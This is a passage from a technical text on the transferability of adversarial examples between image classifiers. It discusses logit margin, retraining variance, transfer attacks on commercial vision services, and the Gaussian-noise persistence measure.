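A κ of 20 is more than enough if the boundaries are parallel, just enough if the angle between them is 60°, and far too small if it is 80°. If two networks trained on similar data have well-aligned boundaries, a moderate κ should be enough, as it was for Carlini and Wagner's two MNIST networks. The distilled network may have needed a larger κ because its boundary was further away, less well aligned, or both.

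The example also answers two objections to the idea that transfer comes from similar boundaries. Other researchers had found that transfer rates change when the two networks swap roles, although similarity is symmetric. With parallel boundaries, the smallest perturbation for A has length 1 and doesn't fool B, but the smallest perturbation for B has length 1.5 and also fools A. These researchers had also found that a perturbation often fools the second network without producing the same wrong label. This can happen when the original class's boundary is in a similar place in both networks but the classes on the other side differ.

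To measure how much transfer depends on the individual image, Katzir and Elovici trained a convolutional network on MNIST and found 100 adversarial examples very close to the boundary for each of 1,000 test images. They then trained the same network 100 more times, changing only the random initial weights, and recorded what share of the new networks each example fooled.

This share varied much more between images than between perturbations of the same image. For perturbations in any direction, including those that give the second network a new wrong label, its standard deviation was 0.18 over all examples but averaged only 0.02 within an image. Some digits apparently lie close to the boundary in most of the networks, so many different perturbations of them transfer, while others are hard to push across the boundary in most of the networks.

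Katzir and Elovici conclude that nobody can reliably predict whether a given example will fool a particular unknown network. Their measurements fit a weaker claim, that we can estimate well from the image what share of networks it will fool, but the outcome for any one network remains uncertain. They chose examples very close to the boundary, where small differences between networks matter most. Pushing examples further past the boundary should reduce the uncertainty when the networks' boundaries are well aligned.

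### Commercial vision services

Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, tested whether perturbations transfer to networks they knew almost nothing about. They computed perturbations on their own networks and sent the images to the vision services of Google, Amazon, Alibaba and Baidu. They tested 180 settings, which varied factors such as the attack, network depth and training method, using 200 images for each of two tasks, object recognition and gender classification.

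Transfer was much less reliable than in the laboratory. The services' error rates on the object images ranged from 6% to 23%, averaged over all the settings for the main architecture. These rates depend on how Mao and colleagues matched labels, because each service returns several labels from its own long list, with confidence scores. They counted an image as misclassified if no suitable label scored above a threshold, and they warn against using the figures to rank the services.

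The minimum-norm attacks did worst, although they are the best at finding small perturbations. On object images, DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack with κ = 0 had misclassification rates about 12 percentage points lower than the fast gradient sign method. This agrees with the laboratory finding that examples close to the boundary transfer poorly.

But κ itself predicted transfer poorly. The researchers sorted the examples into five groups by depth, measured on the network used to compute them, and found that greater depth did not clearly increase transfer (p = 0.303). The gap in softmax probability between the wrong class and the next most likely class did predict transfer (p = 0.002). They also ran the Carlini-Wagner attack with increasing values of κ, and on one of their networks, raising κ from 60 to 200 did not improve transfer to Amazon's service.

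These results conflict less with the earlier ones than they appear to. Carlini and Wagner varied κ on a single network, while the five groups pooled examples from many networks. A depth of 20 may be large on one network and small on another, so pooling can hide a relationship that holds within each network. Also, a p-value of 0.303 means only that the data did not establish an effect.

The probability gap reduces the problem of scale, and it changes mostly at small depths. With two classes, the gap is 0.46 at a depth of 1, 0.99 at a depth of 5, and almost exactly 1 at greater depths. If the first few units of depth help transfer and further depth adds little, the probability gap will predict transfer better than κ does. This would fit the plateau Carlini and Wagner saw above κ = 20. The increase from 60 to 200 may also have been entirely on such a plateau, but at a much lower transfer rate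 because the boundaries were poorly aligned.

The comparison at large κ is also complicated because the attack had a fixed number of iterations and failed more often as κ increased, so each value of κ was tested on a different set of images.

The perturbation's ℓ2 length was a better guide to the misclassification rate than κ. Its correlation with that rate was above 0.8, compared with at most 0.41 for the ℓ∞ length. To check whether length alone could cause errors, Mao and colleagues randomly moved every pixel value up or down by a tenth of the range, repeating this until the result fooled their own network or they had tried 1,000 times. The services misclassified between 16.5% and 39.1% of these images, even though the perturbations used no gradients.

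This finding complicates every claim that depth past the boundary causes transfer, because raising κ also makes the perturbation larger, and some of the transfer may come from damage to the image. Li and colleagues compared their examples with those of an attack that improves transfer by randomly resizing the image at each step. In most cases, requiring greater depth produced similar transfer rates with smaller perturbations, so size alone doesn't explain their results. However, neither study varied depth while holding size constant.

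The exact percentages apply to the networks and services tested, and newer ones may behave differently. But whichever networks are tested, κ can only be compared between them after accounting for the scale of their logits. And however far an input is pushed past one network's boundary, it won't fool another network if the perturbation's direction doesn't cross that network's boundary.

### Persistence

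Depth is measured in logits, so it doesn't directly measure how much the image can change before it loses the wrong label. Bell, Glickenstein and colleagues (2024) measure this with random noise in *Persistent Classification*. They add Gaussian noise to an image and define its γ-persistence as the largest standard deviation σ such that, at every smaller σ, at least a share γ (usually 0.7) of the noisy copies keep the image's label. They estimate it by repeatedly halving the range of σ and testing noisy copies.

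For a flat boundary at a distance D, the noise formula from the beginning of this section gives

$$\sigma^* = \frac{D}{\Phi^{-1}(\gamma)},$$

which is 1.9 times D for γ = 0.7. An image at a distance of 1 has a persistence of 1.9, and an adversarial example 0.01 past the boundary has a persistence of 0.019. Exactly on the boundary, persistence is zero, because only half of the noisy copies keep the label. Multiplying all the logits by the same number doesn't change it, so persistence avoids the problem of scale that affects κ.

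Like any test with random noise, persistence estimates the input margin poorly, because the noise almost never lands in a thin spike of another class close to the image. Bell and colleagues see this as an advantage, because they want to describe the general shape of the region around an image. A γ closer to 1 makes the measure more sensitive to rare labels but requires many more noisy copies.

The table gives average 0.7-persistence for natural and adversarial images on a range of networks. The MNIST and ImageNet values are not directly comparable. The ImageNet images were all goldfinches that several attacks had changed to other classes.

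| Network and dataset | Natural images | Adversarial images |
|---|---|---|
| One layer, strongest regularisation, MNIST | 1.92 | 12.22 |
| One layer, weakest regularisation, MNIST | 0.93 | 1.68 |
| Two hidden layers of 200 units, MNIST | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| Convolutional, 512 channels, MNIST | 0.79 | 0.09 |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.0155 | 0.0049 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 0.0146 | 0.0011 |

On the larger networks, adversarial images tolerated less noise than natural ones, by a factor of about 3 for AlexNet, 9 for the convolutional MNIST network and 13 for VGG-16. On the single-layer networks, adversarial images tolerated more noise than natural ones. Bell and colleagues explain that fooling these simple networks takes such large perturbations that the resulting images are often more stable than natural ones.

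In a single-layer network, the boundary between two classes is essentially flat, so the smallest possible perturbation would have almost no persistence. To reach an average of 12.22, the attack must also have pushed the images well past the boundary, deep into the wrong region. Persistence therefore depends on where an attack stops as well as on the network, and a low value may mean only that the attack stopped early.

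A curved boundary can also lower persistence. Noise spreads over thousands of directions, so if the boundary bends even gently around a perturbed image in all of them, the small effects add up. For example, if noise with σ = 0.1 is added to a CIFAR-10 image 0.1 from a flat boundary, 84% of the noisy copies keep their label. If the boundary instead has a curvature of just 0.01 in every direction, 99% keep it when the boundary bends away from the image and 30% when it bends around the image. A natural image and a perturbed one at equal distances from the same boundary can therefore have very different persistence.

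Bell and colleagues looked for this asymmetry along the straight line from a goldfinch to a version that VGG-16 labelled "indigo bunting". Persistence dropped sharply at the boundary, which they interpret as a sign that the boundary curves in favour of the natural class. A flat boundary would also produce a drop, but persistence would recover at the same rate on the other side. To distinguish curvature from a shallow crossing, we would have to compare points at equal distances on either side of the boundary.

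Larger amounts of noise affected the perturbed goldfinch less predictably. As σ increased, "indigo bunting" soon lost its majority, and the original label "goldfinch" regained the lead over a short range of σ before other classes took over. In some other examples, noise removed the wrong label but the original label never regained the lead.
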